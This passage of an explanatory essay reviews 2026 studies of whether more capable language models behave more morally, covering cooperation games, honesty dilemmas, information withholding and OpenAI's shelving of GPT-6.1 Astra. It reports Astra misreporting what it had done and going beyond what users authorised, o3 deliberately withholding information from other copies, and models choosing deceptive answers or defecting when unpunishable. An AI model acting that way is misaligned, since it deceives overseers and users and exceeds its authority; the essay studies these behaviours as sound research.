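Another of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini, gave more mixed results. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. But it free-rode in 7% of decisions at the lowest setting, none at the middle and 30% at the highest. More reasoning seems to have made its choices more extreme rather than more selfish. The result for the highest setting comes from a single run of the game, so it could easily be due to chance.

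Reasoning improved models' moral advice in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), where models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once. They favoured it more often after reasoning, and their choices were generally more honest the longer they reasoned.

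Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models were finding good arguments for honesty. They had another model read the reasoning without the final decision and predict the choice. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time for honest choices but only 53% for deceptive ones, which is close to chance. Deceptive answers also changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question or added random noise to the network. Reasoning may therefore act like one of these disturbances, returning the model to its usual answer, which is honesty.

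Reasoning may have moved models towards the expected answer in both kinds of test. An assistant is expected to advise honesty, and the expected answer to a game theory problem is to keep the points. This would explain why reasoning had opposite effects without assuming that it makes models kinder or greedier. But almost any result could fit this explanation unless researchers decide beforehand what the expected answer is.

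### Newer models in the same kinds of game

The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely disappeared by 2026, at least in games played only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all the recent models it tested nearly always chose the selfish option, including two that did not use extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

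Tewolde and colleagues told every model to earn as many points for itself as it could, so their result partly measures how closely the models follow instructions. In their three-player public goods game, GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time, whereas it had contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game. The instruction probably explains much of the difference, and Tewolde and colleagues' request for step-by-step reasoning may too.

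They then changed the rules so that cooperation could be profitable. The table shows the models' average earnings on a scale from 0% (what they would earn if everyone were selfish) to 100% (what they would earn if everyone cooperated).

| Rules | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| One game, no additions | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
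| Contracts that pay players for cooperating | 80% |

The models mostly justified cooperating by appealing to their own interests. Such cooperation is moral behaviour in the sense used here, but, like Bostrom's machine for calculating pi, it does not require a social motive.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that eight of nine models almost always defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated when told that their partner was similar enough to them. They switched at a similarity score between 60% and 80%.

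Self-interest can explain this as well. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the partner will make the same choice as you with probability *p*:

1. Cooperating earns 2*p* points on average.
2. Defecting earns *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*.
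3. Cooperating is better if 4*p* is more than 3, so if *p* is above 75%.

A similarity score is not the same as *p*, but the models behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. More reasoning brought them closer to the theory. They could behave this way without caring about a partner who resembled them.

More capable models also make fewer mistakes about when cooperation benefits them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a "harmony game", in which cooperating is in every player's interest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while older models without extended reasoning did not. In the main experiment, the newer models also responded more strongly to how their partner played.

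### Opposite trends at different companies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found that cooperation did not change in the same direction across newer models from different companies. This suggests that greater capability does not have a strong effect on cooperation. The table shows how often successive small models cooperated.

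| Company | Earliest model | Middle model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) |
| Google | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

Across all 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. The models were much more alike in tests of strategy, such as bidding in auctions. Affonso therefore attributes cooperation mainly to each company's training.

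Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smallest about 40%. Greater capability might explain some of this gap, but so might the difference in opponents. The largest models played only against computer programs with fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played against other models. The largest models also played each condition only once.

Two models can have similar cooperation rates for different reasons. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Claude cooperates for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not reason that it can defect in the last round without being punished.

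A single game can also be weak evidence of a model's social motives. Llama 3.3, one of Affonso's models, contributed the most in the seven-player game, but in the other experiment it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. Although the two experiments had different rules and prompts, a strong social motive should not depend so heavily on them.

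### Helping when it costs nothing

Selfishness cannot explain a refusal to help when helping has no downside. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Copies lost nothing by sharing, and the researchers told them all to cooperate and earn as much as possible for the group. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted on time completed 204 tasks.

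Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 65%. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17%, although the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between eight models' results and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With only eight models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −.6 to +.8, so capability could have had a large effect in either direction.

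Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When a program answered every request, o3 achieved 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it achieved 15%. They conclude that o3 withheld information, and the models' private reasoning often supported this interpretation. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been withholding.

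The test may not separate the two causes that cleanly, though. In the original version, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when the requests were automatic. A model that was simply unwilling to share would have refused in both versions. The automatic requests may have confused it, perhaps because there were so many.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

Tests of models doing realistic work are better evidence of conduct than games, and developers run many of these tests themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised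 without checking with them.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. A model that gives up less easily has more opportunities to break rules, so this improvement may be connected to the safety concerns.

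OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a newer model can behave worse than an older one in ways that matter to its developer, though it is hard to tell how much worse without published figures. The decision does not show that greater capability was the cause, since OpenAI had also changed the training. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, so it evidently expects different training to change the model's behavior.

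Such decisions also make it harder to learn from released models. If companies withhold capable models that behave badly, the capable models they release will be unusually well behaved. Researchers who studied only released models would overestimate how much capability improves conduct. Studies that recruit only in prisons have a similar problem, because they miss callous people who stay out of trouble.

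### Whether pursuing goals produces morality

One argument predicts that moral reasoning will emerge in capable machines because they have to make value judgements to achieve anything difficult:

1. An agent with a goal has to rank its options by how well they serve the goal, and decide which risks are justified.
2. Difficult goals require many smaller ones, which compete with each other. People, for example, need both to eat and to feed their children.
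3. An agent with many competing goals has to weigh a drastic act against all of them. Checking every combination of 1,000 goals would take about 10³⁰¹ steps, more than any computer could manage.
4. Capable agents with many goals would therefore be slow to do anything drastic.

The argument weakens the orthogonality thesis only slightly, because the final goal could still be anything. The first step is true, but ranking options is not the same as caring about others. When o1-mini worked out that contributing nothing would earn it the most, it was also ranking its options. The third step assumes that an agent has to check every combination before it acts, but people have many competing goals and use rules of thumb instead, and some still start wars.

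Having several goals also does not ensure that an AI system will prioritize the moral ones. OpenAI presumably wanted Astra to finish difficult tasks, stay within its authority and report honestly, but Astra got better at the first and worse at the other two.

A better version of the argument is that some goals are easier to combine with competence than others. For example, programmers who reward a system only for completing the video game *Minecraft* usually fail, because the system almost never gets that far by chance. They do better if they also reward it for exploring and collecting resources, but it may then come to value exploration for its own sake. So intelligence and goals may not be independent under a particular method of training, even if every combination is possible in principle. But valuing exploration and resource collection would not make a machine kind, and it might take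 resources from people.

Cooperation could be useful in the same way if other agents reward it. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. In single games, average earnings fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. In repeated games, they rose from 59% to 99%. Competition between models therefore favoured cooperation only when partners could retaliate. A machine powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have the same reason to be selfish as a model in a single game, or as Gemini 3 Pro in the final round.

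### Separating capability from training

Companies usually train newer models more thoroughly to behave well, and they also use more reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as programming. Both kinds of training can affect conduct, so a change in conduct between models does not show the effect of capability. Suppose an old model admits its mistakes in 70% of tests and a new one in 80%. Capability might account for the whole improvement, or training might have added 20 points while capability took away 10. If the new model scored 60% instead, capability might have helped while reinforcement learning lowered the score by more.

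A better experiment would vary capability and training separately:

1. Train small, medium and large networks on the same text.
2. Fine-tune copies of each network in two ways. One set of examples teaches only how to follow instructions, and the other also teaches consideration for other people. Every size gets the same examples.
3. Test knowledge, advice and conduct separately. To test conduct, give the models ordinary work in which they could hide a mistake at someone else's expense, since they may recognise a famous game.
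4. Compare how conduct changes with size under each kind of fine-tuning.

The results might look like these invented percentages of mistakes that the models admit:

| Fine-tuning | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Instructions and consideration | 60% | 70% | 80% |

This would resemble case B in the earlier equation, in which intelligence improves conduct only when social motives are strong enough. If both rows rose by 10 points at each step, the results would resemble case A. Current comparisons cover only parts of this design. For instance, Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, but they measured what the models recommended and did not vary the fine-tuning.

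About 400 tests of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. But more tests of one network would show only how that network behaves, and a small change in training can make a model broadly hostile, as happened in the experiments with insecure code. Researchers would therefore need to train several networks of each kind, which would be expensive at the largest sizes.

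Networks trained on the same examples may still end up with different motives. A larger network might learn more consideration for others from those examples, as a quick child might learn more from the same upbringing. That would support the view that intelligence helps to build motives, but only when someone provides the examples. To check this, researchers could adjust the number of examples until networks of different sizes showed the same consideration in simple situations, and then compare them in harder ones.

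The networks fine-tuned only to follow instructions would still have learned from human writing, so they might imitate concern for others. Researchers could get closer to *S* = 0 with systems that learn entirely from rewards in a simulated world, as some game-playing programs do. They could place these systems among agents that need help and see whether the more capable systems helped more. If the rewards came only from a system's own success, any help it gave would probably be a means to that success. Researchers could test this by removing the other agents' ability to repay the help.
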